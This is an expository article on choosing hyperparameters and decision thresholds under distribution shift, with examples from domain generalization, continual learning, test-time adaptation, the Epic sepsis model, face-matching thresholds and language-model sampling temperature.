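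The baseline was ordinary training, which pools all the data and ignores which domain each example came from. Eight other algorithms were designed to use the differences between domains. The team tested every algorithm with 20 random settings for each test domain, on seven image datasets, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. The table gives average accuracy on the unseen domains.

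| Selection rule | Baseline | Best rival | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 66.0% |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 62.9% |
| Target domain | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 69.2% |

No other method beat the baseline by a full percentage point under any rule. The baseline also beat the best published results on four datasets. On PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best published result. The comparison with published results is less fair because the baseline used a larger network and stronger data augmentation than most earlier work.

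The selection rule can greatly affect how invariant risk minimization (IRM) compares with the baseline. IRM is designed to ignore cues that hold in some domains but not in others. One of the seven datasets, Colored MNIST, tests this with handwritten digits whose color predicts the label differently in each domain. Under pooled validation, IRM scored 51.8% on it and the baseline 52.0%. When settings were chosen using target data, IRM scored 70.2% and the baseline 58.5%. A paper could therefore report a lead of almost 12 points or no lead from the same code. On the other six datasets, IRM trailed the baseline by 1.8 points on average, even with target data.

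Pooled validation probably fails here because color still predicts the label in the validation data, so settings that make the model rely on color get high scores. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives this explanation for a similar pattern, in which versions of a model with high validation accuracy did badly on the test domain.

Colored MNIST also accounts for most of the apparent weakness of leave-one-domain-out validation. Without Colored MNIST, the baseline averages 69.5% with pooled validation, 68.7% with one domain left out and 70.7% with target data. Most of the remaining gain from target data comes from Terra Incognita, a set of real wildlife-camera photographs, where the baseline rises from 47.2% to 52.7%. On the other five datasets, access to the target changed the baseline's accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Old validation data were therefore good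 enough for most of these shifts, but a builder could not have identified those shifts from the old data.

### Attempts at a better rule

Researchers still use target data to choose settings, as in the main results of *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) and *PEER pressure* (2025). *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends the practice as more realistic, because few practitioners would deploy a model without checking it on a small sample from the target domain. That argument is sensible for deployment but weaker for a benchmark, since anyone with labelled target data could also train on them, and the baseline should then get the same chance.

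Without target data, a hyperparameter search can miss good settings. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) plots every model trained in its search. Many did well on the new domain but weren't selected by validation on a held-out training domain. This affected every method that tries to correct for differences between domains, but hardly affected the standard method.

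Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether a selection rule that uses the training domains more cleverly would help. The rule starts with 64 settings and keeps the 16 that do best in pooled validation. It then picks the one with the highest leave-one-domain-out mean minus the standard deviation across domains, which favors steady performance. A setting that scores 80, 80 and 80 across three domains gets 80, while one that scores 90, 85 and 68 gets 71.6 despite its higher mean of 81.

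Zaveri designed the rule on two datasets, froze it, and then tested it on 14 target domains from two other datasets. On average it beat pooled validation by 0.10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to +0.96. It did better on five domains and worse on nine, ranging from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. By the rule's own score, all 14 of its choices were better than the pooled choice, so the search worked but the score was a poor predictor of performance on the target. Training noise was also large enough that the better choice depended on the random seed on 11 of the 14 domains.

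The interval is wide enough to include a useful gain, so this doesn't prove that such rules are worthless. Zaveri also used only one small pretrained network and 200 training steps per run. According to *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (Lyou, Choi and colleagues, 2026), many newer methods start instead from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The finding that nothing clearly beats the baseline was not tested with CLIP.

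### When the same recipe gives different models

Settings A, B and C differed in something a person had chosen. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that models can behave differently on new data even when every chosen setting is the same. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the old distribution.

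D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine only that difference. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day and fit the early cases equally well. But the first pair predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 4.5%. When they fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D. That value is a hidden hyperparameter that validation on early cases could not have tuned.

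For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from one pretrained checkpoint, varying the seed and the starting weights of the new layer. They tested all 80 models on corrupted versions of the ImageNet images and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

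| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the originals. If their scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about 11 points apart. Accuracy on the original images didn't reliably predict which copies would do well on the corrupted ones.

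The seed explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy, though. Average accuracy on pixelated images fell by 56 points, and even the best copy would probably have reached only about 25%. The extra variation between seeds was also small on ObjectNet. Seeds matter more when comparing two settings with one training run each, because a six-point difference on pixelated images could easily come from the seeds.

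The same thing happened in a system that checks photographs for eye disease caused by diabetes. Ten copies that differed only in the random starting point for fine-tuning agreed closely on photographs from familiar types of camera, but less well on those from a type missing from the training data. The test on the new camera had only 287 images, which would increase the variation by itself, but a statistical test that allowed for the sample sizes still found a difference (p = 0.007).

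### How far accuracy on old data predicts accuracy on new data

However, models that do better on old data usually do better on new data too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found strong correlations between performance on old and new data across many architectures, hyperparameters, training set sizes and training lengths. These held for variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, satellite images, wildlife photographs and estimating an object's position. If this is generally true, ordinary tuning on old data is also the best preparation for a shift.

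The reply is compatible with the results of D'Amour and colleagues, because the correlation between accuracy on old and new data depends on how much the models' accuracies vary. Suppose accuracy is 15 points lower on new data than on old data, with random scatter that has a standard deviation of 2 points. Among models spread evenly between 60% and 90% on old data, the correlation is 0.97. Among models whose old accuracies have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, like the ResNet-50 copies, the same scatter gives a correlation of 0.05. Accuracy on old data can therefore separate good models from bad ones but be little help in choosing among the best few when their scores are nearly equal.

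In Zaveri's measurements, the average rank correlation between pooled validation and target accuracy was 0.87 on the eight target domains where all 64 settings had target scores. The setting chosen by pooled validation was 0.9 points worse than the best of the 64. The best setting beat the median by 2.8 to 9.5 points, depending on the domain, so tuning on old data captured much of the available gain.

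The correlation can be weak for reasons other than near-ties. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images. Colored MNIST is a more extreme case, because the cue that raises accuracy in one domain can lower it in another. Before relying on the correlation, a builder should ask whether the model could be using a cue that won't predict the label reliably after the shift.

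### Continual learning tuned on one dataset and judged on another

In continual learning, a model trains on data that arrive in stages. In the most studied form, it learns a few new classes at each stage and must still recognize the earlier ones at the end. Researchers usually run the whole sequence with many settings, choose the best and report its score on the same sequence. A real user can't do this, because the data for the later stages don't exist when the first stage begins.

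In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, Cha and Cho (2024) chose settings on one dataset and evaluated them on another. They tried 30 random settings of each algorithm on the first dataset, running each setting on five orderings of the classes. They then ran each algorithm's best setting on the second dataset, which had the same number of stages and of classes per stage, and reported that score. The study took more than 8,000 runs.

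In one test, the two datasets were separate sets of 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives accuracy averaged over all ten stages.

| Algorithm | Year | Dataset used for tuning | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| WA | 2020 | 69.5% | 72.9% |
| DER | 2021 | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| FOSTER | 2022 | 72.0% | 68.4% |
| MEMO | 2022 | 71.3% | 71.4% |

The new classes seem easier, so the gaps between algorithms are more informative than the scores. FOSTER went from 2.5 points ahead of the older WA to 4.5 points behind. MEMO went from 1.7 points ahead to 1.6 behind, which is small enough to be noise. The result also depends on the measure, since FOSTER and MEMO both stayed slightly ahead of WA on the new dataset in accuracy after the last stage.

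Their original papers had also reported small leads over DER, but in this study DER was already ahead on the tuning dataset, so the new dataset can't be the reason they lost that lead. The new dataset did increase DER's advantage over FOSTER from 0.9 points to 8.7. Part of this may come from the search, which gave both algorithms 30 trials although FOSTER had 13 hyperparameters and DER had 8. A third recent algorithm, BEEF, failed to train on some random seeds in this test, even with its published settings.

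The largest reversal involved two algorithms that start from a pretrained model. With their published settings, EASE beat the older Adam-Adapter by 5.1 points on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. Cha and Cho then tuned both on CUB-200 and ran them on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. EASE trailed by 11.4 points (67.7% to 79.1%). But when they tuned both on half of the ImageNet-R classes and tested them on the other half, EASE led by 3.8 points in a 20-stage version.

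EASE's settings therefore seem more to blame than the algorithm. Tuning on birds had given a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 64 images. Tuning on ImageNet-R classes gave a rate of 0.03 and batches of 16, so each pass through the data had four times as many steps, each scaled by a rate three times as high. A model pretrained on photographs probably needs little change to handle birds and much more to handle drawings, so settings tuned on birds would adapt it too little for drawings.

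A setting that works well on one dataset can also become unreliable on another. RanPAC was the best of the pretrained group in most tests. But when Cha and Cho tuned it on ImageNet-R and ran it on ImageNet-A, a set of hard-to-classify photographs, its final accuracy over 20 stages was 38.5% with a standard deviation of 31 points. The result depended mainly on the order of the classes or other chance differences between runs, and a user gets only one run.

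### Models that keep learning after deployment

If nobody can choose well for the new data in advance, the model could adjust itself when they arrive. Test-time adaptation does this without labels. TENT, a well-known method, changes some of the model's parameters to reduce the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability the model gives to class k. A prediction split 60–40 between two classes has an entropy of 0.67, and one split 99–1 has an entropy of 0.06. The formula makes no reference to the right answer, so a model can reach zero entropy by assigning every image to the same class with complete confidence. Small steps may sharpen predictions that were mostly right already, while large or repeated steps can push the model towards that useless solution. The learning rate and the number of steps control which of these happens, and there are no labels with which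 to tune them.

*Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports tests of models that adapted to 15 types of image corruption in turn. One method, TENT, had a lower error than the unadapted model on each of the first four types, for example 54.0% against 66.8% on the second. It was slightly worse on the fifth, and its error was above 99% from the sixth onwards. Its average error over all 15 was 87.1%, against 60.2% for the unadapted model. A developer who tested only the first four types would have recommended TENT. Two more careful methods, SAR and ETA, avoided this collapse and kept their average error below 49%. The comparison didn't vary the learning rate, so it doesn't show how much of TENT's failure a smaller one would have prevented.

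Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did vary the learning rate in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* Accuracy differed between the best and worst rates they tried by 5.3 points for TPT, which adjusts the text prompt for each image, and by 7.1 points for TPS, a related method. TPT's average gain over unadapted CLIP on four naturally shifted datasets was smaller, at 2.7 points. They saw less of the severe collapse that is common with older methods. In medical imaging, *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) also describes adaptation as highly sensitive to the learning rate, the number of steps and the number of layers updated.

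One workaround is to tune on a labelled benchmark and reuse the settings elsewhere. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tried this for long runs, choosing learning rates on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted images, and applying them to other datasets. The transferred rates helped two methods, AdaContrast and RoTTA, but a third, CoTTA, did better with its default.

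Another option is to choose the setting with a score that needs no labels, such as entropy, or consistency, which measures how well predictions agree when the input changes slightly. Entropy can mislead because a collapsed model gets a perfect score. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) found that consistency could pick a setting close to the best one, but only by a small margin over worse ones. When the test data were repeated ten times to make a longer run, the gap between choosing with and without labels generally grew. Label-free selection therefore becomes less reliable in long deployments, where a bad learning rate has the most time to do damage.

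Some recent methods seem less fragile. *Ramen* (2026) reports that the learning rate is among the most critical hyperparameters in test-time adaptation, but that the best value for its own method stayed much the same across datasets and model sizes. That is good evidence for a default, at least on shifts like those the paper covers. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports tuning on 5% of a single held-out set and using those settings on every benchmark. Its success on several benchmarks is encouraging. It also reports that slight changes to the settings had a negligible effect on performance, but this is weaker evidence, because in the quadratic example a small change to the learning rate also made almost no difference until the curvature came close to the limit.

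## Decision thresholds in deployed classifiers

Most deployed models have parameters that stay fixed after training, and the main setting users can still change is the decision threshold. Changing it requires no training, so a vendor can ship the same default to hundreds of customers and let them adjust it. But the same threshold can produce mostly correct alerts in one place and mostly false alerts in another.

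### From a score to an alert

Suppose a classifier scores each hospital patient for a disease, and the software alerts a nurse when the score reaches a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who get an alert, and specificity is the share of patients without it who don't get one. (Hyperparameter sensitivity is a different quantity, the performance lost by sharing one setting between tasks.) Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. The nurse mainly notices the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct.

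With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, 1,000 patients produce these alerts:

| Share with the disease | Patients with the disease | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 2% | 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |

The model and the threshold are the same in both rows, so this is a case of label shift. Total alerts fall from 240 to 114, and a manager who counted only alerts might think the system had improved.

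The calculation is simpler with odds. An alert multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), which here is 0.8/0.1 = 8. Odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 1, and odds of 1 to 49 become 8 to 49.

Sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold can also change between populations. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies of prediction tools from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software. Two of the studies used a threshold of 45 for an index meant to identify patients near the end of life. Among people aged 65 or older, sensitivity was 23% and specificity was 98%. Among patients with metastatic cancer, sensitivity was 63% and specificity was 70%. The cancer patients probably had higher scores whether or not they died, so more of them crossed the threshold.

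### Three causes of bad alerts

When a nurse complains about false alarms, the threshold may be wrong for the setting. Suppose the score is an accurate probability p, a false alarm does harm F and a missed case does harm M. Alerting does (1 − p)F of harm on average and not alerting does pM, so an alert is worthwhile when p is above F/(F + M). If a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold is 10%. If the same model is used for the same patients on a short-staffed ward, where each false alarm does three times as much harm, the best threshold is 25%.

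The scores may also no longer be accurate probabilities. A model is calibrated if about 30% of the patients it scores at 30% have the disease, and likewise for other scores. If only the disease rate changes, falling from 20% to 2%, each patient's true odds of disease fall by a factor of 12.25, and a score of 50% now corresponds to a risk of 7.5%. The hospital can recalibrate by dividing each patient's odds by 12.25 and keep the threshold at 10%, or it can leave the scores alone and raise the threshold to 58%. Both methods send alerts for the same patients. If more than the disease rate has changed, the hospital needs local labelled data to work out the risk that each score now corresponds to.

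The model may also have stopped ranking patients with the disease above those without it. AUC measures this as the chance that a patient with the disease scores higher than one without it. At an AUC of 0.5, alerts for 30% of patients will typically catch only 30% of cases. Moving the threshold or recalibrating can't fix this, because neither improves the ranking. The hospital needs better inputs, retraining or a different model.

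### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released a model in 2018 that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations. The researchers used a threshold of 6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that this was within Epic's recommended range.

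The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

Epic replied that the researchers had "picked a low threshold value", suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital needs to set its own. But a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and a lower one would have raised even more alerts.

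Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. If scores for patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of cases at this AUC would mean alerts for about 65% of the patients without sepsis. The same assumption predicts a sensitivity of 31% at the measured specificity of 83%, close to the measured sensitivity of 33%. The main problem was therefore that the model ranked patients poorly by risk, which changing the threshold would not have fixed.

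Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. These patients had sepsis and an alert but didn't receive timely antibiotics. The model raised alerts in about 38 hospitalizations for each of these patients, a ratio that some hospitals might consider worthwhile.

Much of the gap between the two AUCs seems to come from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases by billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues,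 2026) cites a later study in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers kept only the scores from before treatment. Epic's reported AUC therefore depended on its definition of a case, which was effectively a hidden hyperparameter.

Performance also differed between hospitals. Patel and colleagues list AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 in one group of nine. The two lowest were at hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and the two highest at hospitals where fewer than 5% did. The rate of sepsis doesn't affect AUC by itself, but hospitals with more sepsis probably have sicker patients overall, which makes patients with sepsis harder to tell apart from the rest. Moving a model to new hospitals doesn't always lower its AUC this much. Epic's index of general deterioration had a pooled AUC of 0.79 in outside studies, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites.

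### More alerts during the pandemic

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused the sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at a threshold of 6, with at most one per patient per day. They compared the week three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

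Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so they had fewer low-risk patients. Even if all the missing patients had been ones without an alert, and nothing else had changed, the share of patients with an alert would have risen only to 14%. The rest of the increase came from additional alerts.

These counts can't show whether the model had become less accurate, because the study didn't check which alerts were correct. The remaining patients were sicker, and many may have needed attention. The study does show that, in at least one health system, a fixed threshold no longer produced a workload that staff could handle. That is a good reason to change the threshold or pause the alerts, even if calibration and ranking were unaffected.

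### Version 2 ranks better but needs local thresholds

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train further on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each fine-tuned it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The new version did better at every site and every threshold, so it fixed much of the problem with ranking patients by risk.

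The team then found the score at each site that would catch 60% of the cases included in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

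Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37. With Michigan's threshold of 14, Emory would catch more cases but also get many more false alerts. Each hospital still has to choose its own threshold because local training didn't make scores comparable across sites.

MetroHealth had the best AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, mainly because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. If MetroHealth had Oregon's sepsis rate with the same sensitivity and specificity, about half of its alerts would be correct.

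The 60% figure also excludes 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because, on Epic's advice, the team discarded scores from the first hour of care if a blood count wasn't yet available. If the model could not have warned anyone about those patients, its sensitivity for all Michigan cases was about 42%.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local training at three hospitals near Boston. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for initial evaluation. Over 31,951 hospitalizations, sensitivity was 62%, and 14.5% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. The default gave reasonable sensitivity overall, but results differed greatly by age:

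| Age | Patients with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% |

The threshold was strict for young patients and lenient for old ones. Separate thresholds could even out the sensitivity, but they wouldn't change the AUC, which was lower for the oldest group (0.75) than for the youngest (0.87).

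Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 for all patients when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour. The first method can overstate the model's performance, partly because patients without sepsis usually go home sooner and have less time to set off a false alarm. Wong and colleagues reported higher prediction-level AUCs, from 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. The two teams combined predictions differently, and only Wong and colleagues' sites had trained the model locally, so it's hard to say how much of the difference is due to the model.

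Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce workload, and Wong and colleagues recommend doing so. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the hour-by-hour AUC fell to 0.53, little better than guessing. They suggest that an early false alarm can suppress a later, useful alert. Hospitals should therefore test the muting period too, even though it isn't part of the model.

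Dutta and colleagues studied a locally trained copy of the sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, in 198,494 hospital visits during 2024. The score was not a probability of sepsis, and they describe its calibration as relatively poor. A clinician who read a score of 60 as a 60% risk would overestimate the risk, because no more than half of the patients with alerts had sepsis at any threshold.

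The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all patients but 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. Choosing a balanced threshold also involves a judgement about how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. If "best balanced" means giving sensitivity and specificity equal weight, as it usually does, then one missed case counts as much as about 33 false alarms when 2.9% of patients have sepsis, but only nine among the emergency admissions, 10% of whom had sepsis. A hospital that adopts the balanced threshold therefore accepts a trade-off it may never have discussed.

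The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are harder to classify. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Only 0.3% of them had sepsis, and they are relatively easy to separate from seriously ill patients.

Local training may have helped somewhat. At Mass General Brigham, 20% of the patients with alerts had sepsis at 60% sensitivity, compared with 14.5% at 62% sensitivity in Tuttle and colleagues' study of the untrained version. But the hospitals and methods differed, and none of the three studies compared trained and untrained versions on the same patients.

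### Amazon's default for matching faces

Face-matching software scores how similar two faces are, and the user's threshold determines which pairs count as matches. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's service, Rekognition, at its default threshold of 80% to compare all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. According to ACLU's *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, the software matched 28 members with other people who had been arrested. Connecticut Public (2018) reported that people of color accounted for 39% of the false matches but only 20% of Congress.

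The test involved about 13.4 million comparisons, and about two in a million produced an error. That error rate would be excellent for unlocking a phone, but in this test it meant one false match for every 19 members searched.

Amazon replied that the threshold was wrong for the purpose. A spokesperson quoted in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) called 80% acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but said police should use at least 95%. Wood's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) raised the recommendation to 99%. Amazon also repeated the test on a set of faces 30 times larger and reported no false matches.

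A higher threshold does reduce false matches, so Amazon's diagnosis was at least partly right. But the ACLU of Northern California objected that Amazon gave all customers the same 80% default without asking what they were using the service for. Amazon's own advice had also varied. POGO's *About-Face* describes an earlier Amazon blog post that used 85% in an example of police work. It also describes an Oregon police department that set no minimum and whose system returned the five most similar faces for every search, even if the person wasn't in the database.

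The default threshold is still 80%, according to *Comparing faces in images*, the current documentation from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Most of the code samples on the page set it to 70%, so a developer who copies one starts below the default. The page recommends human review before any decision that affects a person's rights. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* recommends 99% where accurate matches are important and warns that even a 99% score doesn't guarantee a match. Amazon now has a moratorium on police use of face matching in criminal investigations, according to AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, which describes the version current in October 2024.

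The percentage sign makes the score easy to misread, because a similarity of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of such matches are correct. An expert told BuzzFeed News that confidence scores are specific to each model and have no meaning by themselves.

Even a tested threshold may not suit a larger database. *Rekognition face matching* reports an outside evaluation at a threshold of 95, using high-quality photos. The demographic group with the most false matches had about 1.2 per million comparisons. At that rate, 100 searches of 25,000 photos each would return about three false matches in total, while a single search of 19 million photos would return about 23.

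### A threshold that police reversed

UK police search the roughly 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database with an algorithm from Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm for the government. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that, at the setting police use, more than 99% of searches returned the right person if that person was in the database. DIGIT, however, gives false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* says the laboratory found such differences at a threshold of 0.8.

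Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced it. But the share of searches with potential matches fell from 56% to 14%, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Police forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later.

The lost matches were probably not all false. If the old threshold was near 0.8 and real searches resembled the test, false matches at rates of up to 5.5% can't account for a fall of 42 percentage points. Neither condition is certain, because officials would not disclose the threshold in use, and images from security cameras may produce more errors than test photos. Amazon's repeat of the ACLU test could not have shown any loss of true matches, because it reported only false ones. No setting of the old algorithm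 seemed to give the police both enough leads and an acceptable level of bias. The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says can run without significant differences between groups.

### Checking a threshold in use

*Rekognition face matching* advises customers to collect representative pairs of images, label each as a match or not, and try thresholds until the results are acceptable. It also recommends retesting periodically, because the images or Amazon's service may change. A hospital can do much the same with past patients, but if the disease is rare, it has to check many of them. To measure a sensitivity of 60% with a standard error of five percentage points, it needs about 96 confirmed cases. If 3% of patients have the disease, that means checking about 3,200 randomly chosen patients. Checking 100 alerts takes much less work and measures the positive predictive value to within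 a few percentage points, but it doesn't show how many cases the model missed.

A hospital can count daily alerts without any labels, and this would have revealed the change in spring 2020 within weeks. To identify the cause, it needs labelled cases to check whether the AUC has fallen and whether each range of scores still carries the same risk. Dutta and colleagues checked the AUC and a measure of precision weekly for less than six months and detected no decline. This is mildly reassuring about ranking over a short period, but calibration could have drifted without affecting the AUC.

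Alerts can also change the labels used to check them. The sepsis definition in Wong and colleagues' study requires a doctor to have ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. If an alert prompts those orders for a patient who doesn't have sepsis, the false alarm may count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by recording the scores without showing them to clinicians, which a hospital can also do before it switches the alerts on.

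## Generation settings in deployed language models

A finished language model still has adjustable settings, which control how randomly it picks each word, how long it reasons before answering and how much text it can take in. Many users never see these settings, and most get the values the provider chose. The provider also writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the user's message.

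### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The temperature T controls how evenly the probability is spread:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, this gives:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
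|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

As the temperature T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. By convention, a temperature of 0 means always choosing that token, which is called greedy decoding.

Top-p removes unlikely tokens altogether. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes it as keeping the most probable tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to p. With p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the first two tokens in the example add up to 0.91, so the third can't appear. In Google Cloud's description, temperature sampling then picks from the remaining tokens, but many open-source libraries apply temperature first. At a temperature of 2, applying top-p first removes the third token and gives the first a probability of 0.62. If temperature is applied first, the top two add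 up to only 0.81, so all three stay and the first has a probability of 0.51. The order is therefore a hidden hyperparameter, and two services can give different results with the same settings.

A presence penalty discourages repetition by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every token that has already appeared. If the first token has appeared before, a penalty of 1.5 lowers its score from 2 to 0.5 and its probability at temperature 1 from 0.67 to 0.31. The penalty also discourages legitimate repetition, such as using the same variable name throughout a program.

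### Why low temperature can cause repetition

Developers long treated a low temperature as the safe choice for factual or logical work. The software company GitLab proposed lowering its default for this reason in *Set the default temperture based on google documentation recommendation*, which quotes Google's advice at the time to start at 0.2 for most uses. A user's post, *Gemini 2.0 flash thinking temperature*, quotes the same starting point from a February 2025 guide. The reasoning is sound for short answers, because if the top token is usually right, choosing any other mostly adds errors.

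Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperatures, and raising the temperature reduced the looping.

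Smaller models looped more often. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which learned by imitating the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 13% of responses to easy problems and 51% of responses to hard ones, so a developer who tested only easy problems would have underestimated how often it looped.

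Pipis and colleagues explain part of this with a simple result about learning. Suppose that at some point in its training examples, the correct next step follows 70% of the time, and a restatement of something already written follows 30% of the time. The correct step depends on the problem, and a weak model can't tell it apart from four other plausible steps. The best it can do is to divide the 70% equally, giving each of the five steps 14%. The restatement keeps its full 30%, because it is easy to recognize. It is now the most probable single choice, and lowering the temperature makes it more so:

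| Temperature | Probability of restating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 0.2 | 90% |
| 0 | 100% |

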